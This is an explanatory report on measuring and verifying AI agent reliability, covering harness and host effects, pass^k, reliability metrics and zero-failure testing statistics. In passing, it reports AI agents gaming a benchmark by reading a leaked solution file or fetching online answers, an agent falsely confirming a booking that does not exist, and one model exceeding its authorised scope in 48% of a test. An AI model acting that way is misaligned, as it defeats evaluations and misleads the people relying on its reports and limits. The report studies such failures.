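# Verifying and Rewarding Consistent Reliability in AI Agents Across Deployments

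## What it means for an agent to be reliable across deployments

An AI agent is a language model and the software that lets it act through tools over several steps. The model alone only turns text into text. The software lets it look up an order, change a booking or run a program, then feeds the results back to it, and this repeats until the job ends. Companies use agents to write software, operate web browsers and answer customers, in many cases with nobody reading the output before it takes effect.

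Reliability is how dependably an agent performs across runs, conditions and time. Most published tests report an average success rate instead. Reliability is harder for outsiders to observe, because the agent a company tested may be very different from the one a customer uses, even if both have the same name.

### What goes into an agent

Engineers call the software around the model the harness. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) defines an agent as a model plus a harness, where the harness is all the code and configuration outside the model, including the system prompt (standing instructions that precede every conversation), the tools and the handling of memory. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) also includes the rules for what follows a failure and when a run may stop. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* uses "scaffolding" for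 the prompt and tool descriptions and "harness" for the loop that calls the model, while Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses the two words interchangeably. The wider sense of "harness", which covers both, is more useful for comparing agents in use because a change to either part can change what the agent does.

The number of tasks a model solves can depend heavily on the harness it runs in. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in four interchangeable harnesses. On 63 hard command-line tasks, Claude Opus 5 solved 36 in a harness called OpenHands but only 19 in one called PI. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 31 in OpenHands and 38 in PI, so a buyer would rank the two models differently depending on the harness. Each figure comes from one scored run per task, so GPT-6 Astra's seven-task gain could be luck, but Claude Opus 5's 17-task drop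 is much less likely to be.

Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found a smaller effect with two other models, three harnesses and 50 tasks. Pass rates differed by at most eight percentage points, and most of the differences could have been due to chance. But the harnesses differed about fortyfold in tokens (the units of text by which hosts bill) per solved task. The effect on success therefore depends on the pairing of model and harness, and nobody can assume it is small without testing.

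The same model can also run on different companies' servers. A host is a company that runs a model on its own servers and sells access to it, whether or not it made the model. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model, anyone with enough hardware can become a host. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many hosts, by default picks a host for each new request by a random draw weighted by price, speed, failures and whether tool calls come back well formed. Two customers who send requests a minute apart may therefore reach different hosts. Hosts can also quantize the weights, which means storing them at lower numerical precision to save memory. OpenRouter lets buyers filter hosts by precision, and the options include "unknown".

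The model version also matters. A snapshot is a fixed, dated version of a model, but a product name may point to different snapshots over time. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) records that the company moved the name "chat-latest" to a new snapshot on August 6, October 7 and November 24, each time recommending other models for production use. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* states that an ID such as claude-opus-5 will always refer to the same weights and configuration, but that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around the model can change, which occasionally produces minor differences in behaviour. In documentation from 2025, Anthropic had told customers that snapshots with the same date were identical across all platforms. Both statements can be true, because a model can behave differently even when its weights are the same.

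### The refund agent

The discussion from here on uses one invented example. A developer sells a customer-service agent that issues refunds. The developer has published the weights of the agent's model, and three firms use the agent through two hosts.

Three firms advertise an agent under the same product name. A shoe retailer buys it from host A, the developer's own service, specifies a dated snapshot and keeps the standard harness. An airline also uses host A, but it requests the model by a "latest" name, and its engineers have rewritten the harness around the airline's fare rules. A hotel chain buys from host B, an independent company that runs the weights at lower precision and charges less.

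A deployment is one agent in use in one setting, with its own model version, host, harness, data and users, so the retailer, the airline and the hotel chain have three different deployments. A test score the developer publishes for the product describes the retailer's deployment at best, and only to the extent that the retailer's orders resemble the test orders. The airline may get a different model next month without doing anything, and the hotel chain has never used the servers on which the developer ran the test.

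### Can it do the task, and will it do it again?

Reliability concerns whether an agent that is capable of a task will do it each time in a given deployment, next month as well as today. For example, two refund agents might each handle 90% of requests correctly. The first fails on every refund split over two payment cards, which make up a tenth of requests, and on nothing else. The second has a one in ten chance of failing on any request. A retailer using the first agent can send two-card refunds to a human clerk and leave the rest to the agent, but a retailer using the second has to check every request or accept the losses.

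A measure called pass^k can distinguish an agent that fails every two-card refund and nothing else from one that fails at random, even if both have an average success rate of 90%. It is the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task, averaged over tasks. With k = 10, the first agent still scores 90%, while the second scores 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced the measure with a test in which one language model plays a customer and an agent has to help within a company's rules. GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, solved fewer than half of the tasks, and its pass^8 on the retail tasks was below 25%.

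Pass^k measures one part of reliability, consistency, which means that the same task under the same conditions gives the same result. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) add robustness, predictability and safety. They tested 15 models released over 24 months and found that reliability had improved only a little while accuracy had improved a lot. The newest models they tested, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are already a generation old. In the customer-service simulation, wrong charges and refunds were the most common kind of rule violation for every model, which bears directly on the refund agent.

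In *New Paper*, a blog post about the same work, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that they might be wrong because reliability could stop mattering once accuracy is high enough. They argue that high-stakes autonomous work would need 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before the pattern of failures stopped mattering, and they doubt that agents built on language models are on course for that. That forecast may prove wrong. But any firm that handles 1,000 refunds a day would get ten wrong daily at 99% accuracy, and one every hundred days at 99.999%.

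The required level of reliability also depends on whether a person checks the agent's work. The refund agent moves money by itself, so it needs to be more reliable than a coding assistant whose suggestions a programmer reviews before using. Producing the same output every time is also not always desirable. As the blog post points out, a creative writing assistant that produced the same story every time would be terrible at its job.

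### Who sees what

The developer builds the model or the agent, the host runs the model, the deployer puts the agent to work in a product or organisation, and the user relies on the output. An auditor is an outsider who examines the system on behalf of one of them or of a regulator. In the refund example their positions look like this:

| Party | Can observe | Gains from reliability | Saves by neglecting it |
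|---|---|---|---|
| Developer (also runs host A) | Weights, its own tests, traffic on its own servers; little of what happens at host B | Reputation, repeat sales | Testing time, delayed releases |
| Host B | Precision, server software, every request it serves; rarely whether a refund was correct | The custom of deployers who measure quality | Memory and hardware on every request |
| Deployers (retailer, airline, hotel chain) | Their own orders, payments, complaints and harness; neither the weights in use nor the server software | Fewer wrong refunds, less staff time on checking | The cost of tests and supervision |
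| User (the customer) | One conversation and one payment | The right sum at the first attempt | The bother of checking a bank statement |
| Auditor | Whatever access the others grant | A name for sound findings | Hours of work on a fixed fee |

No one in the table sees the whole system. If the hotel chain notices a run of wrong refunds, it can't tell from its own position whether the cause is the model, host B's servers or its own settings. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the openly published model Kimi, faced a similar problem. Its *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes how users kept reporting odd benchmark scores. Many cases came from users' mistakes with the settings that control how the model selects words. Others did not, and after testing various hosts, the team concluded that differences between its own service and third-party hosts were widespread.

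Disclosing the host's precision would be of limited help to the hotel chain. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, noted in 2025 that knowing the precision level may not be enough to predict how a hosted model performs. He described tool calling as especially fragile, because models learn particular conventions for it in training and a host has to reproduce them exactly. This fragility matters for a refund agent, which does nearly all of its consequential work through tool calls.

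A deployed system can also change after it has been tested. On September 25, 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a bug that had degraded their understanding of images, and advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations. If a retailer had tested either model on photographs of damaged shoes on September 24, its results would have been outdated the next day. OpenAI announced this change, but after a silent update, which materially affects a deployed system's behaviour without public disclosure, the retailer would have had no reason to doubt its results.

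### What there is to verify

Verification is any act that takes effort or resources and reveals whether an agent's output, conduct or identity is as claimed, so "we checked the agent" can describe quite different work.

The smallest check covers a single output, such as whether a customer got the right refund. Reading the conversation isn't enough, because an agent's closing message may confirm a flight booking when the airline's database holds no reservation. Anthropic distinguishes the transcript, the record of everything that happened in a run, from the outcome, the state of the world afterwards. Its sample test for a refund agent checks the records for a resolved ticket and a processed refund, and the log of tool calls for an identity check, an amount of no more than $100 and a confirmation to the customer. A second language model grades the tone. Deployers are well placed to run such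 checks because the orders and payments are in their own systems.

An agent's general behaviour includes how it would handle requests that no customer has made yet, so one correct refund is a single data point. Learning about general behaviour requires running many tasks, repeating them, and varying the wording and the conditions. Anthropic describes how the purpose of a test shifts over an agent's life, from "Can we do this at all?" to "Can we still do this reliably?"

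Whether the system in use is the one that was tested is a separate question. The hotel chain may have excellent test results for a snapshot and want to know whether host B is running that snapshot at the precision and settings used in the test. Evidence that lets an outsider link a published evaluation to the system in use is called a chain of custody. The Kimi team built a verifier that runs a set of benchmarks on a host of its model and compares the scores with those of the official service. A full run took about 15 hours on two servers, each with eight GPUs (the specialised processors that run such models). Because the verifier checks identity through behaviour, matching scores show only that the host performs like the official service on those benchmarks. A clear mismatch means that the host has a problem somewhere.

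None of these checks can replace the others. The retailer may know exactly which snapshot it has, but that snapshot may still be bad at refunds. The airline can test general behaviour thoroughly in March and learn little about April if the "latest" name starts pointing to a different snapshot in between. A track record, the dated history of an identified agent's successes and failures in use, also becomes less useful as a guide once the agent is no longer the same one.

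### Hidden until someone pays to look

Casual observation reveals little about reliability. Suppose the retailer's agent gets 97 refunds in 100 right, and a manager reads 20 cases at random. The chance that the manager finds nothing wrong is 0.97²⁰, or about 54%, even though the agent makes 30 mistakes in every 1,000 refunds. Customers will report some of the mistakes, but those who received too much money have little reason to complain.

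Checking an agent more closely costs more. *Trust or Check?* (2026) models users and developers as players in a repeated game in which every check costs the user something. *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (2025) treats trust as reduced monitoring, in which a player who has seen enough good conduct from a partner checks only occasionally. It likens the cost of monitoring to the cost of auditing an AI system. Trust in this sense is an observable choice, so one could measure the retailer's trust in its agent by counting how many refunds its staff still inspect, regardless of how the managers feel about the agent.

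Each check a deployer skips also gives someone else less reason to take care. Host B uses less hardware for each request it serves at lower precision, and it loses the hotel chain's business only if the chain notices a decline in quality and traces it to the host. Economists call this moral hazard, the temptation to skimp on quality when the buyer cannot see the effort and pays anyway. It doesn't require bad faith. An engineer at host B who can spend a week either lowering costs or hunting for rare malformed tool calls knows that customers will see only the lower costs.

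The reliability the three firms get therefore depends partly on who pays for checking and how much they pay. The hotel chain could commission a 15-hour test of host B, but the host's other customers would benefit from any repair without contributing, so each customer has a reason to wait for another to pay. Kimi's developer stepped in because users were blaming its model for problems that hosts had introduced. It published its verifier for anyone to run and promised a public leaderboard of hosts' results, so that hosts would have something to lose from poor scores.

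## Measuring whether an agent repeats its successes

A public leaderboard gives developers and hosts a reason to care about reliability only if its score reflects reliability. The usual score is an average success rate. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, for example, ranks agents by the share of 122 professional tasks they pass. If each task is run only once, the average can't show whether an agent would succeed again. *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026), which ran clinical agents repeatedly, concludes that one run shows whether an agent was right but not whether it is consistent. Testers therefore run each task several times, and the score depends heavily on how they count the results.

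### At least once or every time

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, whereas pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. Both are averaged over tasks and equal the plain success rate when k is 1. As k increases, pass@k rises or stays the same, while pass^k falls or stays the same.

Pass@k suits models that write code, because a programmer can generate ten versions of a function, run the tests and keep one that passes. The shoe retailer can't do that with refunds, because its agent gets one attempt per customer and a wrong payment leaves the account immediately.

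Suppose two refund agents both succeed 80% of the time on average. The erratic agent has an 80% chance of success on every task, while the predictable agent always succeeds on 80% of tasks and always fails on the rest. The erratic agent's pass^5 is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, compared with 0.80 for the predictable agent. But the erratic agent's pass@5 is higher, at 1 − 0.2⁵, or 0.9997, while the predictable agent's is still 0.80. A buyer who reads only pass@5 would therefore pick the erratic agent, even though it gives the retailer more trouble.

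These two agents are the extreme cases. Any agent that averages 80% has a pass^5 between 0.33 and 0.80, depending on how far its failures cluster in particular tasks. Real agents fall in between. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) cites GPT-4o's results on τ-bench's retail tasks, where it solved 61% on a single run but had a pass^8 of about 25%. If it had had the same 61% chance of solving every task, its pass^8 would have been about 2%. Many of its failures therefore clustered in particular tasks, but it was also inconsistent on a large share of the tasks it could solve.

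Testers cannot observe these probabilities directly, so they run each task n times, count c successes and estimate pass^k as C(c, k) / C(n, k), the share of all groups of k runs that contain only successes. If the refund agent succeeds in 8 of 10 runs, 56 of the 252 groups of five contain only successes, and the estimate for pass^5 is 0.22. Raising the observed success rate of 0.8 to the fifth power gives 0.33, but this method overestimates pass^5 on average, because a lucky test result raises the fifth power more than an equally unlucky one lowers it. The matching estimate for pass@k, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2021, is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

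*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) derives how much both estimates vary from one set of runs to the next. With five runs per task and k = 5, each task scores either 0 or 1, so a test of the erratic agent on 26 tasks would have a large standard error, about nine percentage points. Measuring rare failures requires far larger samples.

Pass^k also depends heavily on the tasks. *Beyond pass@1* finds, across 23,392 runs, that reliability falls faster than linearly as tasks become longer and more complex, so a good score on short tasks can't be carried over to long ones. Toloka's *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem* reports pass^5 for 18 models on routine enterprise tasks, where the best, GPT-5.5, reached 52%. That figure deserves some caution because Toloka sells data and evaluation services to AI developers, which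 gives it a commercial interest in showing that agents need more work.

### Twelve metrics in four groups

An agent can score badly on pass^k because it is erratic or because it can't do the tasks. Rabanser and colleagues tried to separate these two causes. They surveyed how safety-critical industries such as aviation, nuclear power and carmaking treat reliability, and found four recurring concerns, which they turned into twelve metrics that run from 0 to 1.

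Four of the twelve metrics measure consistency. One of them, outcome consistency, is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds at a given task. A task scores 1 if its outcome is the same on every run and 0 if the agent succeeds on exactly half of them. The predictable agent therefore scores 1 and the erratic agent 0.36. An agent that fails every task on every run also scores 1, because (2 × 0 − 1)² = 1. This is reasonable for a measure of repetition, but it means the score should always be read alongside accuracy.

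Using five runs per task also inflates an erratic agent's score. The observed success rate varies around the true rate, p, and squaring makes this variation raise the score on average. For n runs, the expected score on a task is (2p − 1)² + 4p(1 − p)/n. At p = 0.8 and n = 5, this is 0.36 + 0.128, or about 0.49. The bias doesn't change the ranking of agents that all ran five times, because it compresses all their scores by the same formula, but it distorts comparisons with studies that used more or fewer runs.

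Outcome consistency figures from preprints of the paper are not comparable with those in the published version. The preprints covered 14 models and used a formula that mistakenly gave zero to any task whose attempts didn't all have the same result, so four successes in five scored the same as two in five. Four readers reported the mistake. The version published at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, uses the corrected formula and covers 15 models.

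Two further metrics compare the paths an agent takes. The first compares how often each type of action occurs in each pair of runs. The second counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one run's sequence of actions into the other's. If the refund agent sometimes checks the customer's identity before looking up the order and sometimes afterwards, only the second metric detects the difference. Erratic paths make an agent harder to audit and may also be a sign that it will fail. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which agents took between 2.0 and 4.2 different action sequences in ten runs of the same question, and inconsistency predicted failure.

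The last consistency metric measures how consistently an agent uses resources such as time, money and model calls. It divides the standard deviation of each resource by its mean, averages these ratios and converts the average x into a score of e⁻ˣ. An average ratio of 0.5 gives a score of about 0.61. An agent could handle every refund correctly and still score badly because its resource use varies, which would matter to a retailer with a fixed budget.

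Robustness measures how well an agent maintains its accuracy when conditions change. Its three metrics cover rewordings of the request, new data formats ("2:00 PM" instead of "14:00:00") and technical faults such as timeouts. Each metric divides accuracy under the changed conditions by normal accuracy and caps the result at 1, so an agent that drops from 80% to 72% scores 0.9. The ratio is not very informative for agents that rarely succeed, since an agent that drops from 10% to 9% also scores 0.9.

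Predictability is how well people can tell in advance when the agent is likely to be wrong. To measure it, the researchers ask the agent after each task to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. Calibration is how closely these ratings match the actual success rate, so a well-calibrated agent succeeds on 80% of the tasks it rates at 80. Discrimination is whether the agent gives higher ratings to its successes than to its failures. It is measured as the share of success–failure pairs in which the success has the higher rating, and guessing would score 0.5.

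An agent can be well calibrated and still have no discrimination, meaning its confidence doesn't distinguish its successes from its failures. Suppose two agents are each right 80% of the time. One reports 80% confidence after every task, so it is perfectly calibrated, but the retailer can't tell which refunds a clerk should inspect. The other reports 90% on its successes and 30% on its failures. Its calibration is worse, at 0.86, because 90% is too low for tasks that all succeeded and 30% is too high for tasks that all failed. But it is more useful, because the retailer can send the low-confidence refunds to a clerk.

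The Brier score combines the two properties. It is the average, over tasks, of the squared difference between the agent's stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Rabanser and colleagues subtract this average from 1 so that higher is better. On this scale, the uninformative agent scores 0.84 and the informative one 0.97.

A reviewer of the preprint on PREreview, a public research review site, objected that self-reported confidence is unreliable and depends on the question's wording. The researchers answer that most customers of commercial models have no practical alternative, because standard interfaces don't expose the model's internal probabilities and training a separate predictor requires labelled data.

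Safety has two metrics. Compliance is the share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rules, such as those requiring it to refund the right amount or check the customer's identity. Harm severity covers only tasks with a violation and weights the worst violation in each at 0.25, 0.5 or 1. The combined safety score is 1 minus the product of the probability of a violation and the average severity. Another language model, GPT-4o, judges the transcripts, and its reliability is uncertain.

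Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score and treat any deterioration in it as a hard constraint instead, because averaging would hide rare disasters. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm the other 1% would barely lose any points. The safety score itself has the same problem. An agent that commits a minor violation in 8% of tasks and one that does severe harm in 2% both score 0.98, though a retailer would probably not consider them equally safe.

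The overall score is the simple average of consistency, predictability and robustness. Only the Brier score counts toward predictability, and the two path metrics count as one so that they don't dominate the consistency score.

### What the fifteen models showed

The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with release dates from early 2024 to mid-2026. Each model ran in one harness per benchmark. The researchers used 165 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. They kept 26 of the 50 tasks in the original τ-bench airline set because Cuadron and colleagues had found errors in the other 24. Every model attempted each task five times. The researchers set the temperature, which controls randomness in word selection, to zero where possible.

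They then repeated the tests under worse conditions. GPT-4o wrote five rewordings of each task, with typos and abbreviations. Other runs changed the format of the tools and their data, or injected faults into tool and model calls with a probability of 20%.

The small gain in overall reliability was uneven, moderate on τ-bench and close to nil on GAIA. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the online dashboard for the study, adds that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors. Its scores, averaged over the two benchmarks, include these:

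| Agent | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Calibration | Discrimination | Robustness to rewording | Overall reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest overall reliability | 74.6% | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Highest accuracy | 80.0% | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.1% | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Lowest accuracy | 16.7% | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.69 |

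The least accurate agent fails five tasks in six, but its outcome consistency is higher than GPT-5.5's and its overall reliability is 0.69, which leaves better agents little room to score higher. Some of the gap between fast-rising accuracy and slow-rising reliability therefore comes from the scale, and the overall score is weak evidence for the paper's main claim.

The individual metrics are better evidence. Two agents on the dashboard are almost exactly 50% accurate, but one scores 0.55 on outcome consistency and the other 0.67, a difference that accuracy alone would not show. Every agent was also more consistent in which actions it chose than in their order, with scores across agents of 0.77 to 0.90 for action types and 0.58 to 0.78 for sequences.

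Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways to solve a task. That may be true, but smaller models also fail more often, and repeated failure counts as consistency. A fairer comparison would include only tasks that both models can solve.

Calibration improved clearly in recent models, especially Anthropic's. It remained poor on τ-bench, where all agents were severely overconfident and only newer Claude models did somewhat better. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA. Even on τ-bench, for most models, setting aside the tasks with the lowest stated confidence worked no better than choosing tasks at random. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 were modest exceptions. The most accurate agent on the dashboard has a discrimination of 0.54, so its stated confidence is nearly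 useless for identifying its mistakes.

The Brier score can be high even when an agent's confidence doesn't distinguish its successes from its failures, because the score rises with accuracy. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists an accuracy of 79.5% and a predictability of 0.84 on one benchmark. An agent with the same accuracy that reported 79.5% confidence after every task would also score 0.84. On the other benchmark, GPT-5.5 scored slightly above the equivalent baseline, with 0.80 against 0.77.

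Most models scored near the maximum for robustness to faults and to new formats, but their sensitivity to rewording varied. The result for faults probably overstates what the agents can do. In the pseudocode in the paper's appendix, the software that injects a fault also retries the call up to three times, with a 30%, then 50%, then 70% chance of recovery. If the experiments followed that code, all three retries would have failed only 10.5% of the time, so agents would have seen an error on about 2% of calls rather than 20%.

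For the published version, the researchers also closed three ways agents could get GAIA's answers. Agents had access to a folder containing the solution file, file paths revealed the benchmark's name, and some agents went directly to online copies of the answers. Such leaks distort reliability scores as well as accuracy, because an agent that looks up the answer will tend to get it right every time.

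Newer models are missing from the dashboard. Princeton notes that it has not evaluated Claude Opus 4.8, and the list also lacks Claude Opus 5 and 5.5, GPT-6 Astra, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon, most of which appear on Snorkel AI's leaderboard. The dashboard also has no models with published weights, so the hotel chain, which rents such a model from host B, won't find a comparable one. The newer models may well be more consistent, but nobody can infer that from their higher accuracy, which is why consistency is measured separately.

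### Why a second attempt fails

Princeton's metrics measure how much agents vary between runs but don't explain why. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) tested possible causes on 361 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate a desktop computer by mouse and keyboard. GPT-5, in a harness called Agent S3, solved about 78% of tasks at least once in ten runs but only about 36% in all ten. On roughly two in five tasks, then, the agent succeeded in some runs and failed in others.

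To compare conditions, the researchers ran each task three times and compared results task by task, because an average can stay the same even when a change makes 30 tasks reliable and 30 others unreliable. McNemar's test compares the number of tasks that go from unreliable to fully reliable with the number that go the other way. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test also detects partial changes, such as a task going from one success in three runs to two.

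Removing randomness in word selection, an obvious possible cause of inconsistency, had mixed effects. When the researchers made three smaller open models fully deterministic, Pass^3 rose from 0.125 to 0.180 for OpenCUA and from 0.152 to 0.205 for UI-TARS-1.5, but fell from 0.222 to 0.166 for a Qwen model. Repeated runs still differed because the computer the agent was operating didn't behave identically each time. Making the agent follow one plan, written in advance from the task and the first screenshot, didn't consistently improve results either.

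Other experiments used stronger models. The table gives pass^3 for each condition:

| Condition | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original instructions | 0.454 | 0.612 | 0.357 |
| Cosmetic changes to the desktop | 0.416 | 0.557 | 0.355 |
| Clarified instructions | 0.576 | 0.673 | 0.382 |
| Up to five retries, told only of failure | 0.557 | 0.668 | 0.496 |
| Up to five retries, with specific feedback | 0.632 | 0.706 | 0.634 |
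| Clarified instructions and a plan from earlier runs | 0.618 | 0.632 | 0.435 |
| The same, with the plan revised once | 0.651 | 0.662 | 0.424 |

The cosmetic changes, such as a different wallpaper, cursor size, dock position or time zone, didn't affect the task. Even so, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reliably solved a net 20 fewer tasks after them. GPT-5 reliably solved a net 10 fewer, which could be chance, and Kimi K2.5 hardly changed.

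Clearer instructions helped more. "Make Times New Roman the default font" could refer to one document or to every future document, and GPT-5 changed only the open document when the benchmark required the global setting. Clarifying the instructions produced a net increase in reliable tasks of 48 for GPT-5, 22 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and nine for Kimi K2.5. Kimi K2.5's gain was too small to rule out chance, although its number of successes per task rose significantly.

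These gains should be discounted somewhat, because GPT-5 wrote the clarifications with access to the benchmark's grading script, and the simulated user who gave feedback also had inside information. One task required the addresses of five self-service machines, but a faulty grading script accepted exactly three. The clarified version required three, and the success rate rose from zero to three out of three, although the agent hadn't become any more reliable at finding addresses. In another case, the feedback included the exact system setting and value that the script checked for. The researchers did correct 25 clarifications by hand, 20 because they had made the task impossible and five because they had made it trivial.

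A deployer is in a better position than this suggests, because it decides what counts as correct. The airline knows whether a refund should go to the original card or become a voucher, and can write that into the system prompt. Specific feedback after a failure is harder to reproduce in real use, because someone has to notice that the agent failed and the payment has to be reversible.

Plans drawn from earlier runs helped GPT-5 and, to a lesser extent, Kimi K2.5. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the initial plan made 15 more tasks unreliable than it made reliable, and the revised plan brought reliability roughly back to where it started. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues suspect this is because Claude Sonnet 4.6 tends to solve tasks with code, whose effects don't show up well in the screenshots another model used to write the plans. Since a fix that makes one model more reliable may make another less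 reliable, a deployer has to rerun its tests after applying one. The experiment also used the true result of each earlier run, which a deployer often won't have.

### Objections to measuring reliability separately

Current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and Rabanser and colleagues expect this to continue because researchers keep designing harder benchmarks as models improve. This weakens the objection that models will become reliable on their own once they are capable enough. Rabanser and colleagues agree that the objection holds for a perfect agent, since an agent that is always right is also perfectly consistent and can state full confidence every time. They compare this to a perfectly accurate classifier, which would also be fair to every group.

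Whether the objection holds depends on the number of repetitions. At 99% average accuracy, pass^5 must lie between 0.95 and 0.99, so the distribution of failures hardly matters over five attempts. It matters a great deal over a thousand, because an agent with a 1% chance of failure on every request would almost never succeed a thousand times in a row.

Another objection is that variation can be useful. An agent that tries several routes may get around an obstacle that would stop a more rigid one, and training for consistency could suppress the exploration through which a model finds better strategies. The researchers reply that users can drop or reweight metrics that don't fit their purpose. That is reasonable for a single deployer choosing between agents, but anyone who publishes a ranking has to settle on one set of weights, and a different set could put a different agent first. The PREreview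 reviewer complained that the paper gives no guidance on choosing weights, and suggested basing them on whether actions are reversible, whether a person supervises and how high the stakes are. The reviewer also asked whether the twelve metrics overlap, which would make the overall score count some properties twice.

The narrow evidence is harder to defend, because two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that a different harness could produce a qualitatively different reliability profile, and they plan to test two widely used coding harnesses, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. They also warn that a temperature of zero may make agents look more reliable than they would be at the settings that give the best accuracy.

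The harness is the biggest difference between Princeton's tests and the airline's refund agent. In Li and colleagues' tests, changing the harness nearly halved the number of tasks Claude Opus 5 solved, and that result covers only accuracy, not consistency. The harness also includes retries, fallbacks and handovers to staff, which are among the main tools the airline's engineers have for making the agent dependable. The engineers can use the same model's score in Princeton's harness to identify which weaknesses to look for, but they would have to run their own refund requests several times each to find out how often their agent repeats its successes.

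## How much testing supports a claim about use

Suppose the airline's engineers test the agent on 300 refund requests and it handles every one correctly. An agent that fails once in 200 requests would still pass this test about 22% of the time, so the result doesn't show that the agent never fails. A test with no failures can only rule out failure rates above some level, and more trials lower that level. Whether the result applies to real refunds, at this airline or elsewhere, depends on what the trials contained and where they ran.

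### What a clean test rules out

If an agent fails each trial with probability p, and the trials are independent, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians rule out any p that would make such a run less than 5% likely. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). Since ln 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small, the highest failure rate not ruled out, called the 95% upper limit, is about 3/n.

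Medicine has used the rule for decades. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to keep it in mind whenever they read of a procedure with no complications. For the refund agent, it gives these figures:

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Wrong refunds still possible at 1,000 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 50 a day |
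| 1% | 299 | 10 a day |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 1 a day |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 1 every ten days |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | 1 every hundred days |

A few failures greatly increase the number of trials needed. *CORE-RL* (2026) calculates that showing a failure rate is below 5%, with 90% confidence, takes 45 trials if none of them fails, 77 if one does and 105 if two do. Testers also have to set the number of trials in advance. If they restart the count after every failure, even a poor agent will eventually complete the required number without a failure.

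A reported failure rate of zero therefore means little without the number of trials. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported that the model went beyond its authorised scope in 0% of cases in a new test, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The upper limit on Astra's true rate would be 14% if the test had 20 trials and 0.15% if it had 2,000. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), which audits zeros and near-zeros reported by AI developers, adds that a 0% given without a trial count could be a small number rounded down. By contrast, *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) reports 604 successes in 604 cases and states that the failure rate could still be about 0.5%.

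Such reporting seems to be rare in safety testing. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) reviewed nine public documents on leading models and found only one result that gave exact numbers of both harmful outputs and trials. AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful prompts, is still large enough to rule out a harm rate of 1%. But a model with a harm rate of 0.1% would have a 59% chance of producing no harmful outputs across all 520 prompts.

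Comparing two systems takes more trials than setting a limit on the failure rate of one. Kaur calculates that an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5% requires about 3,679 trials on each system. A few hundred refunds on each host are therefore too few for the hotel chain to find out whether host A makes half as many mistakes as host B.

### Aircraft and driverless cars

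Engineers faced the same arithmetic long before language models. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) considered the requirement that critical systems in civil aircraft have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. They showed that an observer with no prior opinion who has watched software run for t₀ hours without failure should give even odds that it will run for at least another t₀ hours without failure. To give even odds of a billion hours without failure, the observer would first have to watch the software run that long, which would take about 114,000 years.

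Fixing faults during testing doesn't remove the need for long testing. In one command and control system, the average time between failures rose 3.6-fold during testing, while the total testing time rose almost twelvefold. The faults that cause failures most often turn up first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the program less. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and the only way to be confident that it hasn't is to run the software for a long time again.

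In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND study, Kalra and Paddock applied the zero-failure formula to driverless cars. American drivers cause 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars have a death rate no higher than this, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test driving alone can't establish safety before release, and call for regulation that can adapt as evidence comes in.

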